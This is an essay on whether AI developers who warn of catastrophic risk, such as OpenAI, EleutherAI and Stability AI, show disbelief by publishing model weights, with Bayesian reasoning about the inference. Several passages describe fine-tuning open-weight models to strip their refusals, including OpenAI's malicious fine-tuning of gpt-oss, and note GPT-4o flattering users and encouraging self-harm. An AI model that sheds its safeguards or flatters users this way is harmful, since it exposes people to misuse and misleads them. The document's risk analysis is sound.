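# Open-weight releases by AI developers that warn of catastrophic risk

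## What a decision to publish weights can show about belief

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone can then download, run and change the model. The leaders of some companies that release weights warn that AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death, loss of human control or something comparably bad. OpenAI is the clearest example. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a public warning about extinction from AI in 2023. In August 2025 the company published two models under the name gpt-oss, after training a copy for misuse to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Meta had by then published weights for years, but its leaders mostly played down fears of catastrophe.

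Releasing a model's weights may suggest that a developer's leaders don't believe their own warnings, since people who thought AI might kill everyone presumably wouldn't give it away. Whether that inference is sound depends on what publication involves, what the leaders actually warned of, and how likely someone who believed the warning would be to publish anyway.

### What publication gives away

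NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, describes weights as numerical values that a model learns from examples during training. They are stored in a file, which for the larger gpt-oss model is 60.8 GiB. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), that model runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. If a developer keeps the file private, the model is closed, and customers use it by sending requests to a server and getting answers back. Developers that publish the file usually hold back the training data and training code, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) prefers "open-weight" to the looser "open source" for most of these models.

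A downloader can fine-tune the model by training it further on new examples, such as legal documents or text in a language the developer neglected. Other common changes include storing the weights at lower precision, removing some of them, or merging several models into one. These changes take far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch. Downloaders can also run the model on their own machines, so a hospital can use it without sending patient records to anyone.

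Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and they filter the inputs and outputs of closed models. Someone who has the weights can also leave the filters off and train the refusals away. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most hope to make the work onerous. Size offers some protection because the largest models need expensive hardware and expertise. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore places the misuse risk from frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time, mainly with well-resourced actors.

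Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can take them back. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI products. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a website that hosts models. Hugging Face could stop many casual users by deleting the page, but determined users could find copies elsewhere. The French company Mistral published one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. When Altman postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests, he wrote in a post reproduced by Gizmodo (2025) that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back."

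After publishing a model's weights, a developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. The owner of a closed model can check who its customers are, watch for patterns of abuse, close accounts and give every user a corrected version overnight. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot trace a harmful use to its source or ban the person responsible, and it can post a safer version but cannot make anyone install it. If it has underestimated the model's dangers, it cannot correct the mistake as it could with a closed model. A person who takes catastrophic risk seriously should therefore find the decision to publish hard, which makes the decision worth studying as evidence of what a developer believes.

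### Who signed the extinction warning

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) reports that the organizers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, and that no leader from Meta had signed. The signatory page, *Statement on AI Risk*, lists senior people at most of the other large Western developers, including several that have published weights.

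| Developer | Leaders who signed | Weights the developer has published |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever, Mira Murati, John Schulman, Wojciech Zaremba | GPT-2 (2019), gpt-oss (2025) |
| Google, with Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Lila Ibrahim, James Manyika | Gemma models |
| Stability AI | Emad Mostaque | Stable Diffusion image models |
| xAI | Igor Babuschkin, Tony Wu | Some Grok models |
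| Microsoft | Kevin Scott, Eric Horvitz | Phi models |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei | No Claude model |
| Meta | None at publication | Llama models |

Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the open-weight research group EleutherAI, signed as well, according to The Decoder's *Existential risk*.

The statement commits its signers to very little. It contains no probability, no date and no mention of weights, and the press release refers to "advanced, future AI systems". Someone could sign it whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%, and a signer who then publishes a weak model has not contradicted it. Signing also required little sacrifice, and some commentators at the time suspected the executives of wanting publicity or convenient regulation. So there is some doubt about what even the warnings show about belief.

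In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, organized a stronger statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. According to the institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), no corporate leader at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic signed. One signatory was Peng Zhang, the chief executive of Z.ai, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its main models. Whatever Zhang privately thinks, a developer can evidently publish weights while its chief executive publicly endorses drastic precautions.

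### Five explanations of the same act

The simple inference is that these leaders publish, so they do not believe their warnings. But disbelief is only one of at least five things that could explain a release:

1. The leaders do not believe in the danger.
2. They expect the danger only from later, stronger models.
3. They think this release adds little to what people can already do.
4. They are worried, but competition or reputation outweighs the worry.
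5. They think wide distribution prevents a different catastrophe, in which a few people or companies hold all the power.

OpenAI's leaders distinguished the risks of current models from those of later ones eight days before the extinction statement appeared. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever raised the possibility of "existential risk" from superintelligence and proposed an international body to inspect it. They also argued that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licenses or audits, because the risks of existing systems seemed comparable to those of other internet technologies. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) similarly describes the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic" while recommending that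 AI at around the current level should "diffuse everywhere".

These posts are good evidence that OpenAI's leaders did not invent the distinction in 2025 to excuse gpt-oss, but weaker evidence that it constrains what the company does. The "current level" of November 2025 was far above that of May 2023, and OpenAI classed it as safe both times. In both passages, OpenAI also argues against regulating ordinary AI products, which it sells. A threshold that moves up with each generation would permit every release, and outsiders can't tell whether the company sincerely holds this view until it declines to publish something because of it.

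In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI suggested that the release added little by comparing the model with open-weight models already in circulation. Altman's own comments are evidence of competitive and reputational motives. In a Reddit reply in early 2025, preserved by Willison, he said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about publishing weights. When gpt-oss came out, heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* interpreted it as a response to Chinese competitors, and Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, observed that the company was still keeping its most valuable intellectual property to itself. A wish to be on the right side of history is compatible both with thinking AI dangerous and with giving little thought to danger.

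A leader could fear extinction from AI and still publish weights because they fear a permanent monopoly more. On this view, a closed frontier model is itself a danger because its owner decides who may use it and for what. The argument has academic support. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists the distribution of decision-making power among the benefits of published weights, and Casper and colleagues, who are mostly concerned with the hazards, also list decentralization of power as a benefit.

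A leader can hold several of these views at once, but they predict different conduct. Someone who fears only later models should stop publishing at some level of capability. Someone who thinks a release adds little to the existing danger should compare each model with its rivals and hold back one that is far ahead. A leader motivated by competition will publish models that help the company and keep closed the ones that earn it money. A leader who fears monopoly should publish the strongest model, since weak ones do little to break a monopoly. A leader who does not believe the warnings has little reason, other than appearances, to spend money testing whether the model could help build a weapon.

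### Total risk and the part that one release adds

Much of the confusion comes from not separating a leader's estimate of total AI risk, across all developers and future models, from the amount a particular release changes that risk. A leader can warn that the total risk is 10% and still decide to publish a model's weights because they think the release adds almost nothing to it.

Even a very small increase in the risk of extinction can mean many expected deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that a release raises the probability of extinction from 10% to 10.001%. With eight billion people alive, that added one-in-100,000 chance amounts to 80,000 expected deaths. A leader who accepted these figures would need to expect a very large benefit to justify the release. A leader who believes the risk is real can publish without misgivings only if they think the increase is extremely small, or that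 the release lowers the risk on balance, for instance by letting independent researchers study how such models fail.

People who assess releases draw a related distinction between absolute and marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total danger a model poses, regardless of what else is available. Marginal risk is the danger its release adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. Kapoor and colleagues built an influential framework around marginal risk, and NTIA adopted the idea in its analysis. NTIA counts a danger as marginal only if it exceeds the dangers posed by closed models, by search engines and other technologies, and by already-published weights.

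This reasoning is sound, within limits. If a would-be poisoner can get the same help from a library, withholding the model does nothing to stop them. So two models with the same absolute risk can have very different marginal risks simply because one came out first. A developer can believe that a model would help a criminal and still see no benefit in withholding it.

But the comparison is easy to abuse. NTIA itself warns that having equally unsafe systems on the market does not make it wise to distribute another one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with existing models can be informative, but rejects clearing each open-weight release by comparing it with the previous one, because total risk could then grow exponentially. If every release is only 10% more dangerous than the one before, each step looks minor,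 but after ten steps the danger is 2.6 times what it was at the start. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers share no common baseline and often measure themselves against their competitors' models, so each can justify a release by pointing to a competitor's last one. Risk can grow this way even if every company is honest and correct about its own step.

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was insufficient to characterize the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons. This gap may persist because, as NTIA noted, researchers mostly study models that are already out, so evidence against a release may arrive only after it. A leader who was confident in 2024 that a new model added no risk was going beyond the published evidence. That confidence could be motivated reasoning, but it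 is different from disbelieving that AI is dangerous.

### The inference as arithmetic

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes it possible to say how much a release should move an observer. In its odds form:

new odds of disbelief = old odds of disbelief × likelihood ratio

"Belief" here means thinking that advanced AI carries a substantial risk of catastrophe, at whatever date. The likelihood ratio is the probability that a leader who disbelieves would publish the weights, divided by the probability that a leader who believes would publish them. A ratio of 1 means the release carries no information about belief. The figures below are illustrative, and both examples start with a 50% chance that the leader disbelieves.

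Publishing a weak model is only slight evidence that a developer disbelieves its own warnings. A disbeliever would very probably publish it, say with probability 0.9, but a believer often would too, say with probability 0.6. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, so an observer who started at odds of 1:1 would move to 1.5:1 in favor of disbelief, a probability of 1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 60%.

A firm that does not sell access to its models loses no sales by publishing the weights of a frontier model, and it gains users and goodwill. If its leader does not believe the warnings of catastrophic risk, the assumed probability of publication is therefore 0.8. A leader who believes them would be giving everyone the strongest available system with no way to recall it, so the assumed probability is 0.05. Publication is then 0.8 ÷ 0.05 = 16 times as likely under disbelief as under belief, which raises the probability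 of disbelief from even odds to 16 ÷ 17, or 94%.

The two cases differ only in how likely a believer is to publish, and the rival explanations affect that probability. The 0.6 in the weak case could arise if half of all believers feared only later models and would publish with probability 0.9, while the other half would publish with probability 0.3. The 0.05 in the frontier case rests on the assumption that hardly any believers think wide distribution protects the world from a monopoly. If that opinion were common among them and raised a believer's probability of publishing to 0.4, the ratio would drop from 16 to 2 and the probability of disbelief from 94% to 67%. Inferring disbelief from a frontier release therefore requires an argument that believers would rarely publish such a model.

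The result also depends on the observer's initial estimate. Someone who had read years of apparently sincere warnings might start with only a 20% chance that the developer doesn't believe them. The weak release would raise that estimate to 27%, and the frontier release would raise it to 80%.

Keeping weights closed is even less informative when the firm sells access to the model, because publishing would destroy much of the value of that access, so a disbeliever would hold back as well. Suppose that a disbeliever would publish the firm's best model with probability 0.1 and a believer with probability 0.02. The probabilities of withholding it are then 0.9 and 0.98, a ratio of about 0.92, so seeing the firm withhold the model lowers a 50% probability of disbelief only to about 48%. A closed frontier model is therefore poor evidence that its owner is worried.

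An observer also cannot simply multiply the ratios from successive releases. Five releases that are each weak evidence, with a ratio of 1.5, would give a combined ratio of 7.6 and an 88% probability of disbelief, but only if each decision were independent evidence. Usually all five follow from the same policy, held for the same reasons, so the later releases add little once the first has revealed that policy.

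### A company is not one believer

The calculation works for a single person, but a company's chief executive, board, investors and staff may disagree. Altman added in his Reddit reply that "not everyone at OpenAI shares this view". That disagreement was about publishing weights, not necessarily about the danger, but it means the later release of gpt-oss reflected the opinion of whoever prevailed.

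Signatures show similar gaps. The Future of Life Institute counted six current staff members at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI among the signers of the October 2025 superintelligence statement, but none of the three companies' leaders. Leaders did sign a milder appeal in July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", in which AI company employees asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on July 28, when it had 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Fortune (2026) reported that the signers included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

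Zhao's signature is the most informative, because no leader at Meta had signed in 2023. The claim that "Meta does not believe in catastrophic risk" may be true of the chief executive but not of the chief scientist. These counts do not measure how common worry is inside a firm, since people chose whether to sign and the firms differ greatly in size. But they do show that a question about belief has to ask what named people with some say over the release believed at a given date.

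### What choices cannot reveal

Economists have long tried to read minds from conduct. Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference, from 1938, infers what consumers prefer from what they buy. The method runs into trouble when outcomes are uncertain, because a choice then depends on what people believe as well as on what they want. Suppose a leader sees a benefit *b* in a release, expects it to raise the probability of catastrophe by *d*, and counts the catastrophe as a loss of *h*, measured in the same units as *b*. Publishing makes sense to that leader if

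*b* > *d* × *h*, or equivalently *d* < *b* ÷ *h*.

If a leader thinks the catastrophe would be a million times as bad as the release would be good, publishing implies that the leader puts the added risk below one in a million. If the leader thinks it would be only a thousand times as bad, the limit is one in a thousand. Observers see the release but not *b* or *h*, so they can't tell whether the leader thinks the risk is tiny, cares little about strangers or badly wants to beat a competitor. The formula also doesn't include the leader's estimate of total risk, which was the subject of the 2023 statement.

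Work on signaling offers a partial way out. It is hard to convey private information credibly when others know of a motive to misrepresent it, a difficulty from which *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* starts. AI executives have motives in both directions: alarm can make a product sound powerful, and calm can keep regulators away. The usual remedy is to look for statements and acts that cost something. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as those for which the sender will pay a price, political, reputational or financial, for failing to follow through. It describes four kinds:

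- tying hands, by making a public commitment in front of an audience;
- sunk costs, which the sender pays at the start, for example by building test facilities;
- installment costs, which fall due later, such as continuing verification;
- reducible costs, which the sender pays at the start and can partly earn back.

Publishing weights fits this scheme badly. It is almost impossible to reverse, which makes it look like a sacrifice, but if the developer has misjudged the model, most of the damage falls on other people, while the developer gains goodwill from the release. Withholding weights is no better as a signal of worry when the company earns its money from closed models. Conduct that runs against the company's own interest is more informative, such as paying for a test that could block a launch, removing a capability that customers want, or giving up revenue. Even here CSET advises caution,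 since not all signals are intentional and companies may weigh losses differently from governments. A company might also test a model thoroughly because it fears lawsuits. The postponement of gpt-oss that Altman announced in July 2025 lasted less than a month and was a fairly small sacrifice. A company would give up much more by refusing to publish a finished model while competitors were publishing theirs.

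## Early cases: GPT-2, EleutherAI and Stability AI

OpenAI had once held back a finished model for much longer than a month. On February 14, 2019, the lab, then a nonprofit, announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. It had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, and GPT-2 could continue a prompt for a page or more in mostly coherent prose. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI declined to publish the full model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and released a version about 8% of the size instead.

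### GPT-2's staged release

The researchers listed four malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive or fake social media posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages. These are ordinary harms, far less severe than mass death or loss of human control. The model was also unreliable. On subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, it produced a reasonable passage about half the time, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

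But OpenAI also had a reason for caution that did not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous. Its charter, published the year before, predicted that safety concerns would lead it to publish less, and OpenAI described the GPT-2 decision as an experiment in how to do that. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said that a field hoping to build artificial general intelligence would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating some. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) recalled that he and his colleagues had looked at GPT-2 and seen all the successors that someone could build just by making it larger.

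By May 2019 OpenAI had settled on a "staged release" of GPT-2. It would publish successively larger versions and study misuse between releases (*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019). The last version came out on November 5 (Synced, *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model*, 2019).

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What OpenAI reported at the time |
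|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Fear of fake news, impersonation and spam |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Many others could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | 50% | No malicious use found, but readers often believed the text |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | No strong evidence of misuse |

(OpenAI at first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 million and 345 million.)

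In August, OpenAI reported a Cornell University study in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI released a language model in the same post in which it wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing them.

Synthetic text was also hard to detect reliably. OpenAI's detector recognized about 95% of the full model's output, but a usable system would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. For example, if 1% of a million posts were synthetic, a detector that classified 95% of both synthetic and genuine posts correctly would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 synthetic posts but also flag 49,500 genuine ones, so about five in six flags would be wrong.

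Before the final release of GPT-2, terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned the model on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and found that it could write propaganda for each. OpenAI went ahead with the release, partly because it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no instance of anyone doing it. In 2025, OpenAI did similar but much more complex misuse testing on gpt-oss.

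OpenAI also wrote that it was more inclined to publish the full model because its text was only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter version. The Cornell team had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. But OpenAI had published the 774-million version less than three months earlier. The full model's gain over the 355-million version was 0.84 points, more than four times its gain over the 774-million version. Under staged release, small gains can therefore add up to a large one, as they can when a developer clears each new model by comparing it with the last. Even the full GPT-2 was harmless enough, and other groups had already released larger language models by November.

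### Was the warning publicity?

Many researchers disliked the decision. VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI’s controversial model is a potential threat to society* reported that François Chollet, the creator of a popular machine learning library, was among those calling it fearmongering and a publicity stunt. In a tweet reproduced by Packt Hub, AI researcher Mark Riedl argued that OpenAI benefited in three ways: the work was good, withholding it made it look better while preventing anyone from checking it, and the lab got to talk about saving the world. The digital rights group EFF objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up.

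EFF had a point, and Clark later conceded it. OpenAI had compared synthetic news articles with real ones, but it had no experiment to support its claim about impersonation, for example. The attention undoubtedly helped OpenAI, whatever its intentions.

Still, what OpenAI did over the next nine months is hard to explain as publicity-seeking. It gave four research organizations access to the full model, published about 250,000 sample texts from each version, built a detector and then reported finding no strong evidence of the misuse it had predicted. None of this made good headlines, and the last finding helped its critics. Two of its researchers, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, explained the caution more modestly than the press did, saying they were not highly confident that people would use the model more for good than for harm. OpenAI had also admitted in February that it wasn't sure the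 decision was right. The lab was probably worried about misuse and also didn't mind the attention.

A better criticism was that withholding the model wouldn't work. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine learning research at Nvidia, said that it would hurt students and poorly funded academics while doing little to stop malicious people from copying the model. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University and their colleagues released the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy while OpenAI was still withholding the original. Cohen argued that withholding slowed defenders more than imitators, because large language models were the best tools for detecting text written by such models. OpenAI later accepted part of this argument and cited help with detection as a reason for its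 final release.

Clark suspects that the caution backfired, and that fewer people would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply published it, because fewer would have wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. This is speculation, and there is some evidence on the other side. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI adopted staged releases after OpenAI did, and the startup AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator.

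### A true warning about the wrong model

According to Clark, every misuse on OpenAI's list eventually happened, but mostly with far better systems released much later, and with less serious effects than he had expected. He thinks he and his colleagues went wrong by imagining what an evil OpenAI would do. Few malicious groups had OpenAI's skills, and abuse spread only once anyone could use the technology through a simple website. He wrote in 2024 that the most disruptive use so far, filling the internet with low-grade text to make money, wasn't on the list.

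A warning about a technology can be right even when the model that prompted it is nearly harmless, so the release of GPT-2 is poor evidence of what OpenAI's leaders thought about advanced AI. Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, three of the seven people who wrote the February post, signed the extinction statement four years later.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 is also weak evidence, because the company gave up little by doing so. It had no product to sell in 2019, and others would eventually have been able to build a similar model. Clark cites an estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train and calculates that the same job cost about $250 by 2024. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the 2024 cost at around $20.

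The false alarm made later warnings easier to dismiss. It also changed Clark's mind about policy. By 2024, while working at Anthropic, he had become wary of licenses for AI developers and of rules that would burden open models, though he still thought strong regulation might prove necessary if AI kept improving as he expected.

### EleutherAI's argument for publishing

OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-2's successor, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In July 2020 Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started a group on the chat service Discord for people who wanted to replicate it in the open, and this became EleutherAI. Stella Biderman, also of EleutherAI, later told the US Senate that the founders felt OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-3 was holding back research on what such models could do and where they failed. The volunteers published a large training dataset, the Pile, in December 2020, and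 then three sets of weights:

- GPT-Neo, with up to 2.7 billion parameters, in March 2021;
- GPT-J, with 6 billion, in June 2021;
- GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion, in February 2022.

Each was the largest open model of its kind when it came out. Even GPT-NeoX was only about a ninth the size of GPT-3, which was by then nearly two years old.

EleutherAI's founders were worried about the safety of AI. *Why Release a Large Language Model*, Leahy's 2021 account of the group's reasoning, describes AI safety as one of the most important problems to work on, if not the most important. Leahy took very seriously the possibility that the first transformative AI would be essentially a scaled-up version of existing language models, so he thought researchers needed to study those models right away, while they were still harmless. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what is going on inside a model,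 requires the model's weights, and some abilities worth studying appear only in large models. He was confident that models the size of GPT-3 could not end the world, because GPT-3 already existed and had not led to a catastrophe.

Leahy also thought that secrecy had already failed. He estimated that OpenAI did more than 99% of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, which showed that a simple method worked if one spent enough money on it. Several companies and institutes had since built large models, and OpenAI expected a lead of about six months at best. Leahy expected the top 1% of dangerous actors to do more than 99% of the harm, and he thought nobody could stop them from getting the technology. He considered selling access to closed models in the name of safety close to security theater. It cost companies almost nothing, while cheap troll farms went on spreading disinformation without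 language models.

The two parts of Leahy's argument conflict. If publishing the weights helps researchers a great deal, it presumably helps some criminals too, and if everyone will soon have such models anyway, researchers will have them without the release. Both points can hold only if the people worth worrying about are much better funded than the average academic. That may be true of states spreading propaganda, but it is less true of fraudsters. In Clark's experience with GPT-2, misuse grew when the tools became easy for ordinary people to use.

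*Publication decisions for large language models* offers a rough check on the claim that publication hardly matters. It estimates that EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX two months sooner if OpenAI had published its training code for GPT-3, with a 90% confidence range of one to six months. For Meta, which had far more staff and experience and was building a model the size of GPT-3, the estimated saving was only two weeks. These are one researcher's judgments, and they concern code rather than weights, but they support Leahy's view that publication barely helps well-funded groups. They also suggest that it helps weaker groups a good deal more, which could be good or bad depending on the group.

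The appeal to inevitability is also somewhat circular, because EleutherAI was one of the groups making such models common. Leahy wrote that if volunteers on the internet could build such a model with donated computing power, just about anyone could, but he was referring to his own volunteers at EleutherAI. He was probably right when he told VentureBeat, for *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI’s GPT-3*, that such models would become common whether or not EleutherAI released one.

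Leahy said EleutherAI would not release a truly unprecedented model, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. That is more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3, and the essay gave no rule for when to stop between those sizes, though it clearly favored publishing models well behind the most capable systems and holding back any ahead of them. Leahy has since maintained that EleutherAI never released anything that would have advanced the frontier, and that it delayed or withheld some of its discoveries because they seemed dangerous.

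### What changed for Connor Leahy

Leahy had faced the same choice in 2019, when he was a student and tried to replicate the full GPT-2 on his own. He used free computing from Google, about 200 hours of his time and 600 to 800 euros. On June 6, Leahy (2019) announced that he would release the resulting model on July 1 unless someone persuaded him not to, but a week later he decided not to release it.

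He explained why in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*. An hour's conversation with Clark and two other OpenAI researchers had taught him a lot but had not convinced him. Buck Shlegeris, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, then persuaded him that the precedent mattered more than GPT-2 did. Shlegeris argued that someone would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that by then researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns, even mistaken ones.

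This argument is stronger than it may look because of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the unilateralist's curse. If ten groups can each publish a model and nine think it unwise, the tenth decides for everybody. The more groups there are, the more likely it is that the one that acts is the one that has most underestimated the danger. A norm of deferring to other people's worries protects against this.

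Leahy gave up little by withholding his copy, which performed worse than even the smallest version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had already published. He agreed afterward that the gesture was symbolic. But the reasoning he had accepted in 2019 also applied to other models, and a year later he was leading an effort to replicate another one that OpenAI had chosen to withhold, which by that reasoning makes EleutherAI look a lot like the tenth group.

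Leahy's later career looks like another reversal. In March 2022 he co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety company with a strict policy against disclosing dangerous ideas. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and that May he signed the extinction statement. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, he then worked with ControlAI, a nonprofit, to persuade governments to halt development of artificial general intelligence, and became its US director in 2026. Critics have accused him of moving from one extreme to the other without substantial new evidence.

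Leahy seems to have been fairly consistent about the danger itself, though. In 2019 he expected something truly dangerous to come, in 2021 he took seriously the idea that scaled-up language models might become it, and in 2023 he asked for a pause on models larger and stronger than any that existed when he wrote his essay. He could support the pause letter without regretting GPT-J, because the frontier had moved from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and his rule from 2021 already implied more caution as models got stronger.

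His opinion of whether restraint could work did change. In 2021 he wrote that keeping the technology from bad actors was futile and that little could stop well-funded groups from building it. Two years later he was asking governments to stop those same groups. Events may explain part of this, since by 2023 world leaders were holding summits on AI safety and people were discussing a pause, but his beliefs had changed too. This matters for interpreting anyone's releases, because a person who fears AI and thinks control is hopeless may publish weights so that researchers and the public can prepare, then campaign for a ban after coming to think control is possible, without having become any more or less afraid.

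### Stability AI and Emad Mostaque

Unlike EleutherAI's volunteers, Stability AI, the London startup that Emad Mostaque led until March 2024, had something to sell. In August 2022 it published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions. It had planned to release the model in stages, starting with a hosted version, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the weights leaked 12 days later. Because the leak came during the first stage, staging the release protected no one.

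Mostaque signed both the pause letter of March 2023 and the extinction statement of that May. Stability published StableLM, a set of language models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, in April, and a stronger image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, in July. These releases did not conflict with the letter, which applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4. People did misuse the image models, and Clark notes that abuse of synthetic images rose once simple tools made them easy to produce. But fake images are not a route to extinction, so someone could consistently fear extinction from AI and still tolerate them.

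Mostaque later expressed a stronger fear of catastrophe than his signature conveyed. In December 2024, after he had left Stability, he put his probability of doom at 50%, without specifying a period. That is a high estimate for someone who had spent years releasing models, but it doesn't establish what he thought in 2022 or 2023.

Emad Mostaque of Stability AI usually said he published models because a few companies should not control AI. When he resigned, he said that more centralized AI would not beat centralized AI, and that he was leaving to work on decentralized AI. This is the monopoly argument, which would justify publishing even quite capable models.

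Releasing the weights also suited Mostaque's company. Stability was competing with better-funded firms that had closed image generators, and it became famous by giving its weights away. In October 2022, two months after Stable Diffusion came out, investors put $101 million into the company. A founder who cared only about money might have made the same releases, so we can't tell from them whether Mostaque cared about anything else. In December 2023, Stability began charging businesses for commercial use of its newer models, while leaving the weights available to download. Someone worried only about concentrated power would have had no reason to charge, but a company also has to pay its staff. His resignation doesn't settle the question either, because investors had been pressing him to go. His conduct is consistent with both his stated reasons and ambition.

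EleutherAI is therefore the best evidence that someone can sincerely fear a catastrophe from AI and still publish weights. Its founders thought their models were too weak to be dangerous and would help make later ones safe. OpenAI's release of GPT-2 supports the first of those reasons, while Mostaque is only a possible example of someone who published out of fear of monopoly. But these were easy cases, since none of the models came close to threatening mass death. Leahy's limit of a quadrillion parameters also shows that the early publishers had no way to measure how close a model was to being too dangerous to release.

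## How OpenAI tested gpt-oss for misuse before release

By 2025 OpenAI had a partial way to tell whether a model was too dangerous to publish, called the Preparedness Framework. Under it, the company tests models for dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). Each area has two thresholds, High and the more severe Critical. A model has High capability in biology if it could give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could find elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat.

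Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had to consider whether someone with the weights could push the model over the High threshold. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers tried to do this themselves. They trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, to be as capable as possible at biology and another at hacking, a method they called malicious fine-tuning (MFT). The resulting models mostly scored below OpenAI o3, a closed model that the company had released in April 2025 and judged to be below High. In biology, they scored at or slightly above the level of the best open-weight models. OpenAI published the study on August 5, 2025, the same day as the weights.

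### Why the released version is the wrong one to test

Developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts. Refusal rates are a poor measure of the harm an open-weight model could do, because an attacker can train the model to stop refusing.

In OpenAI's tests, the released gpt-oss scored 0% on a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it outscored human experts. A developer that tested only the released version might have concluded that the model contained no dangerous knowledge.

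*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues) found the same pattern in two other open-weight model families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, at sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Removing the safeguards substantially increased dangerous capabilities, especially in the larger models. Testing only the released version therefore probably underestimates these capabilities by more as models improve.

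### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to gather specialized data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They assumed this attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch; anyone who could would have little need for OpenAI's weights.

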